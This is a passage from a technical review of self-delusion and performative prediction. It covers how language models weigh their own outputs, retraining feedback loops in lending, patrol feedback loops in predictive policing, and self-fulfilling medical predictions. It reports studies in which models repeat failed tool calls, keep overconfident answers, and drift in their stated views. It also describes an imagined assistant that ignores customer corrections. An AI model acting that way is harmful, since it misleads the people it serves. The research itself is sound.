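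Douglas and colleagues trained this model for 2,000 steps on expert games, then for another 2,000 on its own games, which they labelled as failures if the lock stayed shut. They trained a comparison model for 4,000 steps on random play. They measured delusion as the relative entropy between the model's probabilities for the lock opening and the correct probabilities.

| Training data | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
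|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

The first delusion score is the natural logarithm of 4, which is the score for a model that assigns probability 1 to the lock opening when the real chance is one in four. Retraining reduced the score almost eightfold, so the model became much better at estimating the chance that its attempt had failed.

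It barely improved at opening the lock. The percentages match 1,667 and 1,746 openings in 10,240 games. If that was the number of games, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

A player who sets the ten fixed switches correctly and then flips each of the others at most once tries at most 6 of their 32 possible settings, and so opens at most 18.75% of locks. Both models' success rates were just below this limit, so the retrained model probably still seldom flipped a switch back, even though it no longer expected its first attempt to work. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a retrained model asked for success can choose strategies that try more combinations, but the success rates provide little evidence of this.

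The comparison model did about as well as blind flipping, since 15 flips pass through at most 16 of the 32,768 possible settings. Random play almost never opens the lock, so the model had few successes to learn from. Douglas and colleagues recommend learning a task's structure from plentiful demonstrations and then removing the delusion with a little further training on the model's own runs. The experiment supports starting with demonstrations but does not show that the second stage needs little training, because both stages had the same number of training steps.

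### Costs and requirements

| Method | Source of expert behaviour | Must the learner act during training? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual teaching | An expert who knows θ and labels every step | Yes | Many tasks with different values of θ |
| Exploration and inference (Vuorio and colleagues) | Stored records | Yes | θ stays fixed during a run and affects the responses |
| Choosing observations from a causal graph (Tagor and colleagues) | Stored records | Depends on the algorithm | The graph is known and correct |
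| Old history as an instrument (Shao and colleagues) | Stored records | No | Additive noise that fades within a known time |
| Retraining on own runs (Douglas and colleagues) | Stored records, for the first stage only | Yes | A fresh θ and a real outcome in every run |

With a simulator and a program that can read θ, counterfactual teaching is the most direct choice because it corrects both the model's actions and its predictions. With a human expert, the workload grows quickly. Ten thousand bandit games of 20 pulls would require 200,000 answers, each about a situation the model had created. If no expert is available but mistakes do little harm, exploration and retraining are more practical.

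In the clinic, a mistake can give a patient the wrong treatment, so a partly trained model cannot be allowed to prescribe just to generate data. This favours methods that use only stored records, but these methods depend most on assumptions that the records cannot confirm. Shao and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for much of healthcare, where hidden influences typically do more than add noise to a decision.

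## What language models infer from their own outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from its context, which includes the tokens it has already written. In pretraining, it learns to make these predictions on text by people who often knew things they didn't write down. When the model writes a guess, the guess looks, in its context, like a statement by someone who knew. The theory of self-delusion therefore predicts that a model trained only on human text will treat its guess as such a statement, and that this mistake should weaken if developers then train the model on its own outputs and their results.

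### The formula for a single word

Ortega and colleagues work through a text of four words. A person writes x₁, the model writes x₂, the person writes x₃, and the model has to predict x₄. Here θ stands for whatever the people who write such texts know, intend or feel that the model cannot see. If a person had written all three words, the posterior would be

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

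Since the model wrote x₂, the correct posterior is

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

As in the bandit, this second posterior omits the likelihood of the model's own choice, but its last factor is still conditioned on the word the model chose. To predict x₄, the model should average P(x₄ | θ, x₁, x₂, x₃) over this posterior.

Suppose a canteen serves tacos on half of all days and cheeseburgers on the other half. People who write "Today's dish is" finish the sentence correctly 95% of the time. The model finishes it with "cheeseburgers". A customer then mentions a smell of tortillas, which is three times as likely on a taco day as on a cheeseburger day.

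Conditioning: cheeseburgers 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.475; tacos 0.5 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.075
P(cheeseburgers) = 0.475 / 0.55 = 0.86

Intervening: cheeseburgers 0.5 × 1 = 0.5; tacos 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
P(cheeseburgers) = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25

The size of the error depends on the kind of text the model is imitating. If the sentence had begun "My guess is", conditioning on it would have caused a smaller error, because people who write those words often don't know the answer.

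Ortega and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has twice corrected the order to tacos. The formula does not quite predict this dialogue, because the assistant also says "tacos" after each correction, and a model that counted every statement as evidence would soon settle on tacos.

### What post-training might change

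After pretraining, developers usually post-train a model, first on example answers and then on its own answers, which people or programs grade. The grades provide the results of the model's own guesses, which human text lacks. Retraining reduced self-delusion in the padlock game because it used real results of this kind. Ortega and colleagues warn that if the model's ungraded writing ends up in a later training set, relearning from it will only confirm the model's biases.

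The philosopher Andreea Esanu doubts that grading is enough. *Scrutinizing the foundations* distinguishes self-delusion from exposure bias, the mismatch between the human text a model sees in training and the model-written text it has to continue in use. Esanu argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer, reduces exposure bias but does not explicitly address the confounding. This seems right as a description of the method, which does not mark the model's words as interventions. But graders who penalise confident falsehoods could still train the model to rely less on its guesses, so whether grading is enough is an empirical question.

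### Recognising its own text

To treat its own words as interventions, a model must distinguish them from text written by others. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for evidence of this ability in the entropy of models' predictions. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero if the model is certain of the next token, and 0.69 nats if the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens.

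Five post-trained models with 27 to 72 billion parameters each answered the same 20 prompts, then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect was not due to one model writing unusually predictable prose. Overall, G. and Lindsey found that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. The difference in entropy between a model's own answers and those of other models was absent at about 2 billion parameters and grew with model size.

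They also tracked OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, through its stages of training. After pretraining alone, its entropy was about the same on its own text as on other models' text. This fits the first half of the theory's prediction, that a model at this stage does not distinguish its own text from other text. After training on example answers, its entropy was lower on its own text, but only when that text was in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended the effect to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks strengthened it.

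The second half of the prediction has less support. In the first two of these stages, the model learned from answers it had not written, so a model can evidently learn to recognise its own text without training on its own outputs.

A model that recognizes its own output may also draw the wrong conclusion from this. Lower entropy could mean that the model has become surer of the facts, which would be self-delusion, or only surer of what it will write. G. and Lindsey found good evidence of the latter. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a post-trained model tends to choose a food before writing its first word. When the experimenters started its answer with "Haggis is", its entropy afterward was higher than when the prompt had asked about haggis. A model asked about haggis can plan its answer and so predict its own next words, without having learned anything about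 haggis.

Surprise also explains part of the effect. Models become more certain after tokens they expected, and a model's own text consists largely of such tokens. When G. and Lindsey strengthened a model's internal signal of surprise, the model's entropy rose. They did not measure the probability the model gives to a fact before and after it writes a guess about that fact, which they would have needed to do to detect self-delusion.

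### Repeating a call that has just failed

Language models can also act by writing calls to tools such as a calendar or a file store. When a call fails, the program around the model usually adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how this affects six small post-trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

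For each test, Gumaan took a correct call to a simulated office tool and altered the call in some typical way, for instance by dropping a required argument. The model then assigned probabilities to four possible calls, including the altered one. The altered call's average probability was 0.06 before the failure appeared in the model's context and 0.54 afterwards.

This resembles the unrewarded pull of arm 3, which raised a self-deluded model's belief in that arm. To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that didn't indicate success or failure. The call's presence in the context accounted for 83% of the rise in its log-probability. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model was self-deluded, treating the call as the choice of someone who knew the right one, or was copying words that had just appeared in its context.

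Other results favour copying as the explanation. When the error message quoted the failed call, so that the call appeared twice, the model became even more likely to repeat it, although the second copy came from the program and gave no evidence of what an expert would do. The error is also much stronger evidence than a missing reward in the bandit. A correct call almost never produces a message that an argument is missing, so even a self-deluded Bayesian would abandon the call after reading it. But in the tool tests, the model was slightly more likely to repeat the call after the error message than after the neutral reply.

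A model can repeat failed calls more often when they are deleted from its context. Gumaan ran a model with half a billion parameters on 24 tasks, always choosing its most probable next token. When failures stayed in the context as usual, 31% of the failed calls were exact repeats of earlier ones. When the program deleted each failure, the figure rose to 80%, because the model received the same text again and wrote the same call, which it cannot have been treating as evidence once it was deleted.

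The study provides limited evidence about self-delusion because Gumaan constructed the failed calls in the main test, rather than using calls the models had chosen, and never presented the same call as somebody else's. All six models were also smaller than the size at which G. and Lindsey found that models recognise their own text.

### Beliefs that shift in long conversations

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated views. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, it changed 72.7%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its views on political questions after reading books and other long texts.

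Self-delusion cannot explain the reading results, because other people wrote the texts. In the conversations, it should have made the changes less likely. A model that treated its own arguments as an expert's testimony would have become more confident in the view it was defending, but GPT-5 often abandoned its view. Its own words may have slowed the change, but the experiment had no condition without them for comparison.

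The shifts also do not look like a straightforward response to evidence. Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each political question from the reading and found no consistent reduction in the shifts. They suggest that the overall framing of the texts mattered more than particular facts, but they leave the mechanism open. Many of the questions also have no agreed answer, so a shift on them cannot be shown to be a delusion.

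### Errors that breed errors

Earlier work described hallucinations that "snowball". After a model states something false, what it writes next tends to agree with it, so its mistakes can multiply. This could happen because the model treats its own false statement as an expert's, or because it favors text that is consistent with what it has already written.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how errors grow in a task that needs almost no knowledge. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it is given one of the words and adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models tested got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right.

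To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the models made. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too did worse as the share of errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, adding 12 to an incorrect total of 140 to get 152 would count as correct. One form of self-delusion, in which a model treats its earlier wrong answers as right, therefore cannot explain the decline.

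A better explanation is that the model infers what kind of writer produced the history. Suppose 95% of such histories come from careful writers, who err on 1% of turns, and 5% from careless ones, who err on half. Before the first answer, the chance of an error is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345. One error raises the probability that the writer is careless from 0.05 to 0.025 / 0.0345 = 0.72. If the model continues as that writer probably would, its chance of another error is 0.28 × 0.01 + 0.72 × 0.5, or about 0.36.

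Whether this counts as self-delusion depends on who made the error. If someone else wrote the worksheet, the inference is correct. If the model made the error, the error is not evidence about which human writer it should imitate, and the formula would leave the chance of another error at 0.035. The error may still be evidence that the model is bad at sums, but that would be a reason to take more care. In the experiment the errors were planted, so a model that inferred a weak writer was right about its history, and its only mistake was to continue in the same way.

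Sinha and colleagues offer a similar account, in which the model continues the most likely pattern in its context. They found no such decline in Qwen3 models when the models reasoned at length before each answer, even if every earlier answer was wrong. These models had gone through reinforcement learning, which may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But the program also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns also helped models without such reasoning, so the result is only weak evidence that training on their own outputs was responsible.

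### The same words from two speakers

The experiments so far haven't compared how a model responds to the same statement when it is presented as the model's own output and as another writer's, while keeping the truth of the matter fixed. Without this comparison, which is needed to isolate self-delusion, even a strong effect is hard to interpret. In the 2026 paper *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, for example, experimenters added a sentence to a model's own reasoning saying that its second-choice action was correct. The model switched every time if the probability of its original action had been below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if it had been 0.95 or more. It may have taken the sentence as evidence, but it might have done the same with advice from anyone.

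*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is the percentage by which a model's recovery rate falls when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across fourteen models without special training in reasoning. For example, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in the user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own reply would have a blind spot of about 65%.

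The blind spot is weak evidence of self-delusion, though. Some of the questions were as easy as 1 + 1, so the model could already answer them, and conditioning and intervening give the same result when nothing relevant is hidden. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the example answers used in post-training, which almost never contain a mistake followed by a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%. Another model had written those examples, so the improvement did not require training on the model's own outputs. Tsui also notes that the speaker and the position in the conversation always changed together, so the result concerns the model's role and not authorship as such.

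In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. Before the final answer, they either showed the model its first answer or hid it, and sometimes added advice supposedly from another model. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

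Without any advice, the model's confidence stayed almost perfectly accurate if its first answer was hidden. If the answer was visible, the model's confidence was too high by 0.21 on average, although the answer added no information about the city. Self-delusion would produce this overconfidence. Simple copying is unlikely to explain it, because in a separate test where the model had to pick the even number, it usually overturned a wrong answer that the experimenters had substituted for its own.

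Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The model changed that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden, so the effect disappeared. They conclude that the model tends to stay consistent with its own answers. They also suggest that it uses its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind that answer, which comes close to self-delusion.

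The comparison is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which a model cannot distinguish its own guess from someone else's statement. Such a model would have given both answers the same weight, but this one gave more weight to its own. However, the theory concerns a speaker who knew the answer, and the other speaker in the comparison was another model with no stated accuracy.

A cleaner test would use a fact that nobody could work out. Suppose a random draw puts a red or a blue card in an envelope, and the model has read many reports by clerks who glimpsed such cards in poor light and were right 80% of the time. It writes a report of its own without seeing the card, and happens to write "red". The experimenters then ask for the lowest price at which it would sell a ticket that pays $100 if the card is red. In the second condition, a clerk who did glimpse the card writes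 the same report. The explanations predict different prices:

| Explanation | Price after its own report | Price after the clerk's report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | $50 | $80 |
| Self-delusion | $80 | $80 |
| Wish to stay consistent | Above $50, whatever the clerks' accuracy | $80 |
| Copying | $50, but repeats "red" if asked for the colour | $80 |

Asking for a price keeps the model from just repeating its words. Varying the clerks' accuracy would help distinguish self-delusion from consistency. If the clerks were right only 60% of the time, a self-deluded model should lower its price to $60, while a model that was only staying consistent with its report would have no reason to. A similar change to the running-total task would test the inference about weak writers. If the wrong totals were attributed to another clerk whose shift had ended, a model that reasoned correctly would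 judge that clerk less reliable and continue to add accurately.

The report in the first condition should be one the model wrote itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models typically say text inserted into their responses was unintentional, so they may not treat it as their own. Running the test on one model after each stage of training, as G. and Lindsey did with OLMo-3, would show whether post-training lowers the first price from $80 towards $50.

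## How a prediction's effect is mistaken for a hidden rate

The bank analyst in the earlier example blamed borrowers for defaults that the bank's interest rate had helped to cause. A numerical version of that example shows the effect of this mistake if the bank keeps retraining its model.

Suppose a bank lends to many similar small firms, and 30% of them would default at its standard interest rate. This base rate is the hidden variable θ. The bank's model announces one default probability q for the whole group, and the higher q is, the more interest the bank charges. The extra payments raise the default rate to

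P(default | do(q)) = 0.30 + 0.25q

The analyst does not know this formula and assumes that the default rate is fixed. The rate was 0.30 among loans made before the model existed, so the bank first announces 0.30. After that, each forecast is the default rate among the previous round's loans.

| Round | Announced q | Default rate that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.394 |
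| 3 | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.400 |

The forecast stops changing at 0.40, because 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.40. It is now calibrated, meaning that 40% of borrowers given a 40% chance of default do default. The analyst, who in the first round was right about θ but wrong about the coming defaults, now predicts the defaults correctly but is wrong about θ.

More data make the analyst more confident without correcting the error. After 10,000 loans with this forecast, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.005, so the true base rate is 20 standard errors away. If the bank considered returning to its standard interest rate, the analyst would still expect 40% of borrowers to default, but only 30% would.

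If a high forecast had prompted help instead of higher interest, making the rate 0.30 − 0.25q, retraining would have settled on 0.24 and the analyst would have underestimated θ.

An analyst cannot detect the mistake from loans made at the final forecast alone. A default rate of 0.40 at q = 0.40 is consistent with a base rate of 0.30 plus an effect of 0.25q, 0.20 plus 0.50q, 0.10 plus 0.75q, or 0.40 with no effect. Data from the earlier rounds, when q was different, could help distinguish these cases, but an analyst who believes the rate is fixed has no reason to check.

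### The most accurate forecast

Neither 0.30 nor 0.40 gives the lowest squared error. Let y be 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, and let the penalty for each loan be (y − q)². If the bank announces q, the average penalty is

(0.30 + 0.25q)(1 − q)² + (0.70 − 0.25q)q² = 0.30 − 0.35q + 0.50q²

which is lowest at q = 0.35.

| Announced q | Default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.30000 |
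| 0.30 | 0.3750 | 0.24000 |
| 0.35 | 0.3875 | 0.23875 |
| 0.40 | 0.4000 | 0.24000 |

A forecast of 0.35 is slightly too low, since 38.75% of borrowers then default. But in this example it has a very slightly smaller error than a forecast of 0.40, because it keeps the default rate further from one half, where yes-or-no outcomes are hardest to predict. This reduces the error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds. The best forecast for the borrowers is q = 0, which leads to the fewest defaults but has the largest error in the table.

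Perdomo and colleagues define these quantities for models in general. The distribution map D assigns to each model the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. For the bank, D(q) is a yes-or-no outcome with a default probability of 0.30 + 0.25q. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(q) = average of loss(y, q), with y drawn from D(q)

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, in this case 0.35. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data from its own use, with those data held fixed. The bank's stable forecast is 0.40. At that forecast, 40% of borrowers default, so no other number fits the data better and retraining returns the same forecast. This comparison holds the defaults fixed, even though a different forecast would have changed them.

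Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Let μ be the amount by which the event's rate differs from one half when the forecast is one half, and let ε be the strength of the forecast's effect. The stable forecast differs from one half by μ/(1 − ε), and the optimum by μ/(1 − 2ε). The loan example has the same form, with μ = −0.075 and ε = 0.25, so the stable forecast is 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.40 and the optimum is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35.

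### When retraining converges

Retraining converged at the bank because a change in the forecast changes the default rate by only a quarter as much. The general condition of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants. Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution moves when the model changes by one unit. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, this distance is the difference between the two probabilities of default, so ε = 0.25. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum upward curvature of the loss as the model changes. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2.

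Their theorem states that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

and that each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the example, 0.25 is less than 1, and the distance to 0.40 falls to a quarter each round, from 0.100 to 0.025 and then 0.006. Roughly, a strongly curved loss keeps the best-fitting model from moving far when the data shift, and a smooth loss limits how hard a given shift can push it.

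The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues can guarantee only that the model ends up near the stable one, and they require a smaller effect, ε < γ/(2β). If the bank retrained on 1,000 loans at a time, its forecast would keep varying by chance around 0.40, typically by a percentage point or two.

If the effect is too strong, retraining can fail in several ways, including by cycling between forecasts. Suppose a navigation app announces a probability q that a road will jam, and drivers avoid the road so readily that the chance of a jam becomes 1 − q. Then ε = 1, which narrowly fails the condition for convergence. An app that starts at 0.30 moves to 0.70, then back to 0.30, and so on forever. A forecast of 0.50 would be stable, but retraining never reaches it from 0.30.

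Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no stable forecast. In the road version, a jam is certain if the forecast is below 0.50 and impossible otherwise. With retraining, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 and is completely wrong every time. The performative optimum is 0.50, with a squared error of 0.25.

When the outcome can be any number, such as a price, retraining can also make the forecasts grow without limit. This can happen if the outcome is 1 + εq, where q is the forecast and ε is at least 1. A probability cannot grow without limit, but if the outcome responds steeply enough to the forecast, there can be several self-consistent forecasts.

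Perdomo and colleagues show that when the loss is linear in the model's parameter, retraining can jump between the two ends of the allowed range, however weak the model's effect on the data is. A linear loss has no curvature, so a slight shift in the data can move the best fit from one end to the other.

Retraining can converge even when the condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues tested this with records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset. They used a formula to simulate how applicants would adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the effect was weak and diverged when it was strong. They also tried taking only one small step towards the best fit in each round. This method converged for weak effects even though none of their settings met its theoretical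 condition.

### Stable forecasts can be poor ones

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable forecast is at most 2Lε/γ from the optimum, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the outcome. In the bank example, this limit is 0.25 and the actual distance is 0.05.

The guarantee becomes useless when the effect is stronger. One of the alternatives that fitted the bank's final records has a base rate of 0.10 and an effect of 0.75q. Retraining still converges to 0.40, where the squared error is 0.24. Announcing 0 instead would cut the default rate from 40% to 10% and the squared error to 0.10. The analyst sees the same loans as with the weaker effect, so they can't tell from the loans how much the bank is losing.

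*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can even be the worst one available. With a base rate of 0.125 and an effect of 0.75q, retraining leads the bank to a forecast of 0.50, which has the highest squared error of any forecast it could announce.

Miller and colleagues also show that, under a condition the bank's distribution map satisfies, performative risk is convex, with a single valley, as long as ε is no more than γ/(2β). This is half the limit for retraining to converge, and equals 0.5 for the bank. With the original effect of 0.25, the bank could therefore find the forecast with the lowest risk, 0.35, by adjusting its forecast step by step and measuring the resulting error. With an effect of 0.75, the risk curve is a hill instead of a valley, and retraining still converges, but to a point at or near the top.

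### How the theory stands

Later work has relaxed many of the original assumptions. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions in which people react gradually, so the data depend on earlier models as well as the current one. If half of the bank's response carried over from the previous round, the forecast would still approach 0.40, but the gap would shrink by 37.5% each round instead of 75%. In other versions, several banks' models affect the same customers, and in some of these the forecasts behave chaotically.

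The original theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is generally not true of neural networks. A later theorem states its conditions in terms of the model's predictions instead, and convexity in the predictions is much easier to satisfy. This also fits most applications better. Borrowers, for example, react to a decision about their loan and seldom know the parameters behind it.

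Stable models remain attractive because they are easier to check. The bank can confirm that 0.40 is stable just by announcing it and retraining, but to confirm that 0.35 is optimal, it has to know how every other forecast would have performed. Kehrenberg and colleagues think, however, that repeated retraining is practical only when data are easy to collect, as in a simulation. A bank may wait years to learn which borrowers default.

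Research on performative prediction has produced much more theory than evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Doing so would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and it would cover only the models deployed. Most experiments instead take a real dataset and add a formula for how people react, as in the credit simulation. These experiments can show that an algorithm works if people behave as the formula describes, but they don't measure how strong performative effects are.

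*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, raises a further concern about retraining. If a model serves one group badly, members of that group may drop out of the data, and later models then fit the majority more and more closely. A model can become stable in this way because the people it served badly are no longer in the data.

### Recorded crime follows the patrols

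In predictive policing, software uses crime records to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers find become part of the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this process with an urn. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B. Every day goes as follows:

1. The police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their one officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
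2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the police add another ball of the same colour.

The true crime rates are hidden and never change. Ensign and colleagues want each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so the colours in the urn should end up in that proportion.

Even if the two rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If there is one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A will probably end up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols, although it has no more crime than B. The officer's later finds never correct the initial records, because most of them come from where the patrols were assigned based on those records.

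If the rates differ, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two neighbourhoods with crime rates of 10% and 11%. The second should get 52% of patrols, but its share tends to 100%. Its slightly higher crime rate leads to slightly more recorded crime, which brings more patrols, and the patrols then find more crime.

This result holds in the limit, and the approach to it can be very slow. With rates of 10% and 11%, an urn that started with one ball of each colour would typically need tens of billions of balls before the second neighbourhood's share reached 90%. The runaway is much faster if the rates are further apart. It is also much faster if old records expire, because each new record changes the shares more when there are fewer records.

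Ensign and colleagues included expiry in simulations based on Oakland, California. They set the urn's initial balls from police records and the crime rates from estimates of drug use. When they paired the two regions with the most records, the one with more records should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

Crime reports from residents help, because they enter the records no matter where the officer goes. If these reports and the crimes officers find have equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the busiest region about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to 56.7%. This assumes that residents in every neighbourhood report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

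One correction is to discard some of the crimes officers find from the data. The police keep a crime found in one neighbourhood with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's share of patrols. Suppose neighbourhood A, with a crime rate of 10%, gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, and neighbourhood B, with a rate of 11%, gets the other 100. The police would then keep each crime found in A with a probability of 10% and each crime found in B with a probability of 90%.

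| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Share of finds kept | 10% | 90% |
| Crimes kept | 9 | 9.9 |

The crimes kept are in the ratio 10 to 11, the same as the true rates. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to groups they sampled more heavily. Because the correction only filters the input, the police can apply it to software they cannot modify. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction by simulating a year of PredPol, a commercial program. Its forecasts had varied widely between runs, but with the correction they fluctuated around the right shares, though they were still noisy.

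The same correction would not help the bank. Reweighting the records can recover the hidden rates in the urn because the forecast affects only which crimes the police see, but the bank's forecast changes the defaults themselves. If every loan carries the mark-up for q = 0.40, no choice of weights will turn a 40% default rate into the 30% that would have occurred without the mark-up. Real patrols may have both effects because they can also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues point out. The correction would then recover the amount of crime under the current patrols, which may differ from the amount without them.

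These results come from models, not from observing a police force using the software. Ensign and colleagues describe the feedback loop as empirically demonstrated, but the study they cite, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, was also a simulation. It ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's police records and a synthetic population of drug users. The models show that updating forecasts on the crimes officers themselves find produces the loop, but they don't measure how far any city's patrols have diverged from where its crime occurs.

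### Medical predictions that stay accurate while patients do worse

A hospital that monitors a prediction model usually checks whether the model still separates patients who do well from those who do badly. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), a model's result on this check can improve because the model is harming people.

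In their main example, a hypothetical hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them and keeps treating those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

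To use invented numbers, suppose that half the patients have each kind of tumour and that radiotherapy has no effect on the slow-growing kind.

| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| After: only slow-growing treated | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of separation. Here it is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because untreated patients are dying, which widens the gap between the two groups.

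Calibration does change, since the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% of them now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that checking calibration cannot distinguish a harmful model from a beneficial one. In their setting, a model that was calibrated before it came into use stays calibrated only if it changes no treatments, or changes them only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A model that changes outcomes therefore loses its calibration, whether it helps patients or harms them.

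Retraining would remove even this warning. A model trained on the later patients would give those with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, and the hospital would still not treat them. The model would then be performatively stable, calibrated and better at separating patients than the original. The 40% survival rate with treatment, which the hospital needs for its decision, would no longer appear in recent data.

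To interpret a change in AUC, the hospital has to know which patients it treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination for a model that divides patients into two groups, assuming that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and that the mix of patients stays the same.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
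| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In the last row, for example, a fall in AUC means treatment has brought the high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower score would lose a model that worked. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Successful treatment makes the forecast look wrong, as with the pupils who graduate after extra help.

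Balcarcel and colleagues also imagine the opposite case, in which the error grows with retraining. A hospital offers an artificial-lung machine only to patients whose chance of survival, as predicted by a model, is at least 10%. The model puts the chance at 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get the machine, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model puts the chance for such patients at 0%. Even if the machines improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show it.

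A prediction can block learning without causing harm. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) calls a prophecy "operative" if it changes only how an outcome comes about. Some of the patients who were denied the machine might have died even with it. The prediction did not harm those patients, but their deaths still seem to confirm it, and nobody finds out which patients the machine could have saved.

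*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. As with the bank's loans, this can work only if some patients received treatment regardless of the prediction. If the hospital follows its 10% rule without exception, there are no such patients.

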